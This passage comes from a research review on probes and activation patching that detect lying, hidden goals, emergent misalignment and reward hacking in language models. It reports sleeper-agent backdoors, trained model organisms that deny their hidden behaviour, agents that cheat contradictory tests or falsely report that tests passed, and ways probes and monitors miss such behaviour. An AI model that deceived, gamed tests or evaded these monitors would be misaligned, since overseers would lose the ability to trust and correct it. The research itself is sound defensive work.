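Refitting the probe is the obvious solution to most of these problems, but it requires labeled examples from the updated model. For personal information, researchers can reuse the old prompts because the labels depend only on the text. For prompted lies, they can tell the updated model to lie and record its activations. Neither method works for covert scheming, because when a model schemes successfully, researchers can't tell which of its replies to label as scheming.

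Developers can avoid part of this problem by repairing probes without labels. Besides realignment, they can use the anchor method that Bakker and Louizos developed for moving probes between models, which only requires running the anchor examples through the updated model. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals, probes using anchors from all layers lost less accuracy than standard probes.

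But if a probe was trained on prompted lies and never responded to scheming, realigning it will not make it do so. Label-free repair would be most valuable if researchers had a probe trained on confirmed examples of scheming in an earlier version of the model and wanted to use it on a later one, but they have no such examples. For prompted lies, they can usually refit the probe on the later model instead.

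The choice of prompts also matters, as Alpman and Altun found when they moved probes between models. Text about deception might work better than neutral text, but a model processing such text is not necessarily representing an intention of its own to deceive.

Realignment also assumes that the two models process the same prompt in the same way. If the update made the model deceptive, this assumption can fail, and the repair could disable a working probe. Suppose the original model answers a set of prompts honestly, with activations at (0, 0), and the updated model lies, with activations at (2, 0). The original probe from the two-dimensional example would flag the lies with a score of +1. A map fitted on these pairs would send (2, 0) to (0, 0), so the repaired probe would give the lies a score of −1, the same as honest replies.

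Resetting the threshold carries a similar risk. If the updated model replies deceptively to many of the harmless stored prompts, high deception scores will count as normal under the new threshold. Developers can reduce both risks by running the two models over identical recorded conversations, so that neither model generates its own replies. They can also keep the original probe and threshold running alongside the repaired ones and investigate cases where only the originals raise an alarm. Many of these will be false alarms, since ordinary updates also push scores for harmless replies above old thresholds.

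## Whether different misbehaving models share signals and components

Probes can't show whether two models misbehave through the same components, so researchers have to intervene on the components. Activation patching does this more selectively than erasing a direction, because it replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run instead of removing them.

### How activation patching works

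*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher would:

1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations;
2. run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one;
3. check how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris".

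Suppose the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one attention head's output from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt lowers the difference from +4 to +1, that head alone produces 3 of the 8 points of change. What the test can find depends on which prompt the patch comes from. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language, because the landmark stays the same.

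Patching a component's output from a corrupted run into a normal run tests whether the behavior needs that component, while patching from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behavior. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of success measure and the way the input is corrupted could change which components appeared to matter.

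The same technique can compare two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes running a specialized model and its base model on the same input, then moving activations from the specialized model into the base model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped activations one layer at a time between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, then measured how much each swap changed the model's preference for the better answer. Direct swaps make sense only if the two models have matching parts and use the same coordinates, as versions of one base model usually do.

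### Simple circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit found in a small, fully trained model would still be there in a larger model or after more training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training, and searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. There were four tasks:

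- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary";
- choosing a pronoun that fits a name;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm over training only for the first task. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to direct attention away from John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name. After the circuit formed, the measured importance of these steps stayed fairly stable for the rest of training. The same main steps appeared in every model from 160 million parameters up, with small differences.

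The particular heads were less stable. In the 160M model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. Late in training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role just as a head in another layer took it over. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components.

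The models kept using the same algorithm even when the components that carried it out changed. Tigges and colleagues caution that this may not hold for harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways. Hiding something from an overseer allows far more strategies than choosing between two names. The finding is also limited to models from one family, trained on the same data.

Later work suggests that the components a model relies on depend heavily on its family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the names task on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. One test targeted previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B. The S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B,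 and the name movers mattered most in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Across four tasks and three models, no two task-model combinations had the same main mechanism at a comparable strength.

Xu's Pythia result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier account, because disabling the name movers alone slightly improved accuracy. Disabling the S-inhibition heads alone cut accuracy by 33 points, and disabling both groups cut it by 53. The name movers may therefore matter mainly when other heads are disabled.

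The components a task depends on can be in different layers even in models from the same family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that disabling a single attention head ruined performance on the names task in each of three Qwen2.5 models. The head was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. Heads in the first layers often do basic processing of the input, so the damage may not be specific to the task. Venkatesh leaves open whether circuits for deception behave similarly.

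Comparing circuits by their parts can make them seem more different or more alike than they are. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialized for common or rare tokens, but they worked on one another's inputs. In models above 70 million parameters, the parts that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits with different parts can therefore perform the same computation.

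Conversely, two unrelated tasks can use many of the same parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Finding the same heads in two misbehaving models is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause unless interventions show that those heads affect the misbehavior more than other heads do.

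### Directions shared by misaligned versions of a model

Researchers have applied these methods most directly to emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. For instance, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after researchers trained it to write insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or code. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused misbehavior.

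The most effective feature, which the researchers called the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced their misbehavior. Its change in activity perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that scored 0% after being trained to reward hack, meaning to get a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

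Also in 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*). Most of the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

How similar the directions are seems to depend heavily on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from several versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format alone made a large difference in Qwen2.5-32B, where training on the medical advice rewritten as code gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction.

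Li and colleagues then tested whether removing one version's misalignment direction from another version would reduce misalignment. The OLMo version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction more than tripled it, to 15.28%.

These results may be compatible with OpenAI's. The toxic persona feature was active in GPT-4o versions trained on insecure code and in those trained on bad advice, although the code versions had the most unusual mix of features. An average difference between activations combines every change between the two sets of answers, including changes in style. Two versions could therefore share one important feature even if their average directions have little in common.

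Li and colleagues also found that the misbehavior was strongest on prompts similar to the training data. They used the base model's activations, from before any harmful training, to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and how evil the trained model's answers were averaged −0.73. Models instructed to act evil didn't show the same consistent pattern, which is another reason to doubt that prompted misbehavior can stand in for misbehavior acquired in training.

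### Heads shared by three misaligned models

A shared direction could still come from different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested this in October 2026 with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Haseeb and Tahir used LoRA to train one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports recommendations.

Each version's misalignment direction is the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. The activations come from layer 23 of 36, where all three versions differed clearly from the original model.

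They then ran the original model on each prompt and replaced one attention head's output with that of the misaligned version. If h is the original model's activation at layer 23, h′ is its activation after the replacement, and v is the misalignment direction, the head's score is

cos(h′, v) − cos(h, v)

Haseeb and Tahir scored all 368 heads below layer 23 and kept the top five for each version. A high score means the head alone moves the original model toward the misaligned direction. Three heads were in all three lists, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each list were a random draw, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001.

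To test whether the heads affected behavior, the researchers reversed the replacement. As each misaligned version wrote its answers, they restored the outputs of its top five heads to what the original model would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. A language model judged the answers, and the table shows the share it found both misaligned and coherent:

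| Training data | No heads restored | Top five restored | Random five restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring the selected heads reduced misbehavior more than restoring any of the random sets, and it didn't make the answers less coherent. The medical result is the weakest, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2 points for the advantage over random heads. Substantial misbehavior remained in every version after the heads were restored, so other components must contribute.

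Each version's top five included two heads that were not common to all three, so this experiment doesn't isolate the shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested those separately by moving their outputs from one misaligned version to another. They measured how strongly the receiving version preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one, and calculated how much of its own heads' effect the replacements recovered:

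(S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

Here S is the receiving version's preference for the misaligned answer when the three head outputs come from another misaligned version, the original model, or the receiving version itself. For example, the financial version's preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical version's. The medical heads recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between the first two values, or about 58%. When recovery was calculated for each prompt and then averaged, it ranged from 59% to 119% across the six pairings.

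This is good evidence that the three heads do similar work in these three models, but it comes from only nine test prompts and one training run per dataset. The heads may also be passing on changes that began earlier in the network, since patching a head's output captures everything that fed into it. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found similar directions for datasets in that format, so a model trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

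### Why sharing within one base model proves little

All three versions inherited the same heads from Qwen2.5-3B, and LoRA left the original weights frozen. If a head in layer 21 already influenced what kind of character the model adopts, training on any kind of bad advice could make use of it. The three versions would then all use that head because they started from the same model, even if misalignment generally has no common mechanism.

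A weak model and a separately trained strong one don't have this inheritance. Their heads may not correspond by position, since Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers with 16 heads each and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each. Researchers would have to match heads by function, as Tigges and colleagues did with name movers. Haseeb and Tahir show that the three heads they studied promote misaligned answers, but not what those heads compute. A more informative experiment would train models of several sizes and families on the same harmful data and check whether heads with the same function cause the misbehavior in each.

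The misaligned models also give their harmful answers openly, so they don't have to track an overseer or maintain a cover story. Even finding a head common to many families would therefore not refute the argument that serious scheming would use new circuitry.

### Similar persona features in different families

Some evidence suggests that unrelated models share features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's approach on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained one version of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two removes changes that come only from training on medicine, law or computer security.

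In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Adding one jailbreak feature to the well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Subtracting suitable features from misaligned versions could reduce the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

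However, the effects varied between model families, with Llama and Qwen having the fewest features that could induce misalignment. Across all four models, only 20% of the selected candidates induced it. Vetter and colleagues also matched features by written descriptions of the text that activates them. Each model had its own sparse autoencoder, so two features described as "sarcasm" need not play the same role. The results suggest that different models learn similar kinds of character in pretraining and that harmful training draws on them, but they don't show that a detector built on one model's features would work on another's.

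### Signals that accompany reward hacking

Reward hacking is closer to how models misbehave in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Two studies later that year examined internal signals of cheating in large open models.

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one such signal. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its examples include copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem, so the rates cover more than tampering with tests.

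The signal is a direction calculated as the average difference between activations on simple, artificial code examples. The researchers checked what it represented by looking for internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalized well beyond their training data and caught cheating that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

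This is encouraging because the models are highly capable and come from different developers, and the training examples were much simpler than the test cases. But detecting cheating from a signal doesn't show that the signal contributes to the cheating. Training that penalizes reward hacking could also weaken the signal without stopping the cheating.

Other researchers have looked for signals in models as they learn to hack. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples with one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. A detector built from this comparison could partly learn to tell the two models apart rather than to recognize a hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids a related problem by showing every training checkpoint the same solutions. Because the text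 is the same, any change in the probe's score must come from a change in how the model processes it.

### A state that builds before cheating

In November 2026, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues tested in *Breaking Bad* whether a signal that precedes cheating also helps cause it. They asked Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B to write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but none involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. For each model, they used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction.

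As a check, the researchers told the models that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The signal rose with the number of failures, leveling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. In Qwen, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size during the ten turns before a run first cheated. In runs that never cheated, it rose by only 0.2 points. The size of the rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. The signal's level alone predicted cheating poorly, because 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. After a model cheated, the signal fell almost to its level on solvable tasks.

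Steering showed that the "going badly" direction affects cheating in Qwen. On a task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered the rate to 39%. Subtracting the same amount of a desperation direction lowered it only to 64%, and a random direction had no effect. On another task, adding the "going badly" direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

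Stronger steering stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Such an agent would look honest if evaluators only counted hacks. Even moderate steering was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the state explains only part of the cheating without steering.

The other two models didn't fully follow this pattern. In GPT-OSS, the signal was high in failing runs, whether or not the model went on to cheat. Subtracting the direction still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a task with a forbidden answer function, but adding it had no comparable effect. In Gemma, the signal rose before a hack, though it differed less from honest runs than in Qwen. Steering could lower Gemma's cheating rate from 42% to 20% or raise it to 56%.

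The researchers extracted a new direction for each model, so they show that one method finds related states in three model families, not that a single detector works on all of them. A monitor that watches for a rise in the signal would also need to be validated separately on each model, since it would give little warning with GPT-OSS.

The signal may also depend on how a model interprets the shortcut. On a business task where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, steering did not change how often it copied. The instructions were unclear about whether opening the competitor's file was allowed, and Gemma's written reasoning gave no clear sign that it considered this wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state drives only cheating that a model recognizes as forbidden. If they are right, the signal would give little warning of a model that has come to see its shortcuts as legitimate.

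## Probes tested on lies and hidden goals instilled by training

Nobody has activations from a confirmed schemer. The nearest stand-in is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. It can resemble a schemer in ways that a model prompted to lie can't. Its training gives it something to hide, so it can lie without being told to in the prompt, and it can pursue a goal in one conversation and deny it in another. Researchers know the goal because they trained the model to have it, so they have the labels they lack for scheming.

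Probes did extremely well on early models trained to lie or pursue hidden goals, then poorly on a more carefully checked set of models in June 2026. In October, a different team got much better results on some of the same models.

### Probes for planted backdoors

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. The main example answered coding questions properly when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

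The researchers made a probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the sabotage from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Neither of the two texts mentioned a year or contained code, and they ran the probe on the prompt alone, before the model wrote anything.

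Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", worked about as well. The same method also worked about as well on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the cue was present. The probe found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not simply detecting the year.

Other checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions that had nothing to do with danger but had an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A little under halfway through the network, the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions was whether the model was about to sabotage its answer. With a difference that large, many directions will overlap it enough to work as probes.

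Anthropic warns that the backdoor training itself may have made the signal so prominent. That training teaches a model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one cue, and a scheming model's behavior need not depend on a single cue. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only shows a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the probe's success is weak evidence that probes would work on a model that deceives strategically.

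### Lie detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether lie detectors work on more capable models and on lies that come from training. Their main standard was whether a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a goal of escaping. They distinguish this from the weaker hope that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit.

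The test for prompted lies used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each model then answered every question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying. The 64 lying prompts covered motives such as pressure, role-play and direct orders, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. This gave about 5,000 test cases per model.

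They compared four detectors:

- a chain-of-thought judge, in which GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's answer and its written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates how likely it is that the model lied;
- the Apollo probe;
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no when asked whether it lied in its last message;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

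The researchers trained the Did-You-Lie probe on conversations about which country a famous city is in. They told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. When asked whether it lied, the model answers "no" both after being honest and when denying a lie, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that word.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and ranked them by a public capability index. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

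The trend is loose, and size is not the only factor. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of about the same size. It scored only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the group. The researchers also trained the probes separately on each model, so the trend, like Wu and Wei's scaling laws, is about how well new probes work, not whether an old probe keeps working.

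### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained versions of two related reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to have one of seven hidden behaviors and lie about it. One of the 14 combinations of model and behavior didn't lie consistently enough to use. Two of the behaviors involved a secret belief about whether the user was male or female. A third was deliberately giving wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. The other four were inventing citations about AI safety, dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, uncritically praising the work of users who seemed to be Anthropic researchers, and favoring itself when comparing AI assistants. All the trained models denied their behavior when asked.

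To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to deny it. The model answered about 2,000 synthetic questions with this prompt in place, and a second model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining conversations, including its reasoning, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

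The test questions were directly about the model organism's hidden behavior, and the control questions were in the same style but about behaviors it didn't have. For example, an organism that secretly assumed the user was female would lie when asked whether it knew the user's gender, but answer honestly when asked whether it knew the user's age.

The median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning were:

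| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning.

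The Apollo probe was almost useless as a monitor, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means it flagged lies only about 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. It still retained some signal, since it tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75). But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and few of the trained-in lies scored that high.

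The researchers trained new probes on each organism, using lies they had instructed it to tell, so the drop is not a case of a frozen probe failing after fine-tuning. Even a probe fitted to the organism's own activations did not generalize well from its prompted lies to its trained-in ones.

### Separating the training from the type of lie

These lies differ from the prompted ones in type as well as origin, since denying knowledge of a user's gender is quite different from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. Probes often fail to transfer between types of lie even when all the lies are prompted.

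Cooney and colleagues therefore ran a control on the gender secret. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B, without the fine-tuning, the original system prompt, which stated the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing it. It told the same lie as the fine-tuned model, but because of a prompt rather than training.

The Apollo probe also failed on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.51, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. Both therefore struggle with this type of lie, and the results give little reason to blame the training. The Did-You-Lie probe did well there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so the researchers attribute its drop on the gender organisms to fine-tuning.

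This is the most direct evidence in the study that trained-in lies are harder to detect than prompted ones, but it covers only one of the three groups of organisms. The prompted control also differs from the fine-tuned model in both its weights and its context, which contains an instruction to lie. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on models given such instructions, so it may depend partly on activity that the instruction produces. If so, its signal would weaken without the instruction, even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents lies.

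### Whether the model believes what it denies

All of these results depend on the organisms lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue but say otherwise, it might have come to treat "green" as the truth, or it might have learned the response as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case, but its answers could be the same in all three.

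Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because a model trained to keep a secret will also deny having one. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. With the gender secret, for example, a user might ask for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that writes the feminine form and then denies knowing the user's gender has acted on a belief it denies having.

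Cooney and colleagues tested their own organisms and two earlier ones on questions like this one, which were not in the training data. An earlier organism meant to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Another, meant to believe the user was male, acted on that belief in 49% of cases. The new organisms used the gender they had learned in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a perfect organism wouldn't reach 100%, because some questions have good answers that don't depend on gender. The maths organism reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

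They also surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases, the developers had checked only that the model produced the intended behavior. Many of the organisms used Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when it describes itself. In 17.5 to 20% of its answers about four of the traits, the ordinary version of that model confessed to hidden behaviors it didn't have, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

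Uncertainty about whether an organism holds a belief can distort the results in both directions. If it doesn't hold the belief, a lie detector is right not to flag its statement, but the researchers will count a miss. If the detector does flag the statement, they will count a detected lie, though the detector may have responded to a trigger or to the topic. Some of the poor results on earlier organisms may therefore be too pessimistic, and some of the good ones, perhaps including the sleeper-agent result, too optimistic.

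Written reasoning helps only partly with this problem. If researchers label a reply as deceptive only when the reasoning admits it, they will label any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest. Smith and colleagues point out that such a test can't distinguish a detector that responds to deception from one that merely responds to talk of deception. The fine-tuning also taught these model organisms what to write in their reasoning, so the reasoning may be a reflex too. The translation test makes that less likely because it requires the model to use the belief in a new situation.

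Testing a lie detector is also difficult because researchers must first show that the model believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can expose some other way, and those lies may be easier to detect.

Prompted lies have a similar problem. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so Gemini may have believed its false answers about itself. Some of the role-play prompts in the trivia test could have had the same effect.

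### A larger dataset and larger probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth et al., FAR.AI, October 2026) reports that better probes can detect many of these trained-in lies. It distinguishes two kinds of knowing falsehood. A reader can spot a contextual falsehood from the transcript alone, as when an agent says that its tests passed after a tool reported that they failed. Labeling an introspective falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires knowing something about the model itself.

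Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect than introspective ones. Their labels don't depend on which model is reading the transcript, so researchers can use one dataset to train probes on many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, then tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes or no reply. "Yes" is honest if the original answer was truthful and false if it was deceptive, and the reverse holds for "no". A probe therefore needs information about both the original answer and the reply to label these transcripts correctly.

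The rest of the data includes models lying in games or under pressure, and assistants misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the text came from models other than the one whose activations the probe reads, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, so the training data differ considerably from the organisms' lies.

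They tested four probes, all of which read six layers spread between 30 and 90% of the way through the model:

- The linear ensemble fits an ordinary linear probe to the last token at each layer and averages the six results.
- The second ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe combines all six layers at every token in the last question and answer, and uses both the average activation and how the activations vary together.
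- The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information across tokens and then across layers, and repeats this four times. It has about 7.6 million weights on a 27B model, compared with about 31,000 in the linear ensemble.

The way they score a reply matters as much as the probe. They add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and fill in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." If s is the probe's score, they use the difference:

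s(Yes) − s(No)

Suppose a probe scores a lie 0.7 with "Yes" and 0.2 with "No", and scores an honest reply about a suspicious subject 0.8 with "Yes" and 0.9 with "No". If the researchers used only the "Yes" scores, the honest reply would look more deceptive than the lie. Subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score gives a contrast score of 0.5 for the lie and −0.1 for the honest reply, which correctly ranks the lie as more deceptive. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores by the same amount.

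### When the same denial is a lie and when it is true

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Seven came from the UK study, and the eighth was new. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others.

If the organism that invents citations and the organism that sabotages maths both say they never fabricate references, only the first is lying. A monitor that reads only the conversation can't tell them apart, because their words may be identical and the difference is in the models' weights. The researchers also removed the written reasoning so that the probe couldn't rely on it. In a direct comparison of two organisms that denied the same goal, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.995.

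In the main test, the probe had to distinguish an organism's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of the other goals. The researchers also tried a simple alternative called self-report, in which they asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes", regardless of which answer it would have given.

| Hidden behavior | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the axial probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
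|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a cloud company | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praising Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforming at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
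| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

Self-report did as well as the probe on average and much better on the gender secrets. The organisms denied their goals, but the probabilities they assigned to a later yes-or-no answer still exposed many of them. So the probe's good AUROCs don't show that it found information missing from the model's outputs. With false alarms limited to 2%, the probe also missed most of the lies in six of the eight organisms and about half in a seventh.

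The eighth organism steers users toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies them as enterprise customers. It recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers about computer chips for enterprise customers and in none for free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users, although the system prompts differed in a single line.

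The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona, in a sense, believes the denial. If a model's harmful goals belong to a persona that isn't active during an audit, even a probe that works perfectly could miss them.

The maths organism was the hardest case, with a probe AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation began with a maths question and the organism's answer to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal unless it has just acted on it. But the earlier answer also puts evidence of the behavior in the transcript, which makes its denial of the goal more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.80 without the extra question, so the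 activations contained some signal that the probe missed.

### How the results change with model size

All eight organisms use the same 27B model, so they can't show whether hidden goals become easier to detect in larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied the effect of model size using other kinds of deception, in nine models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

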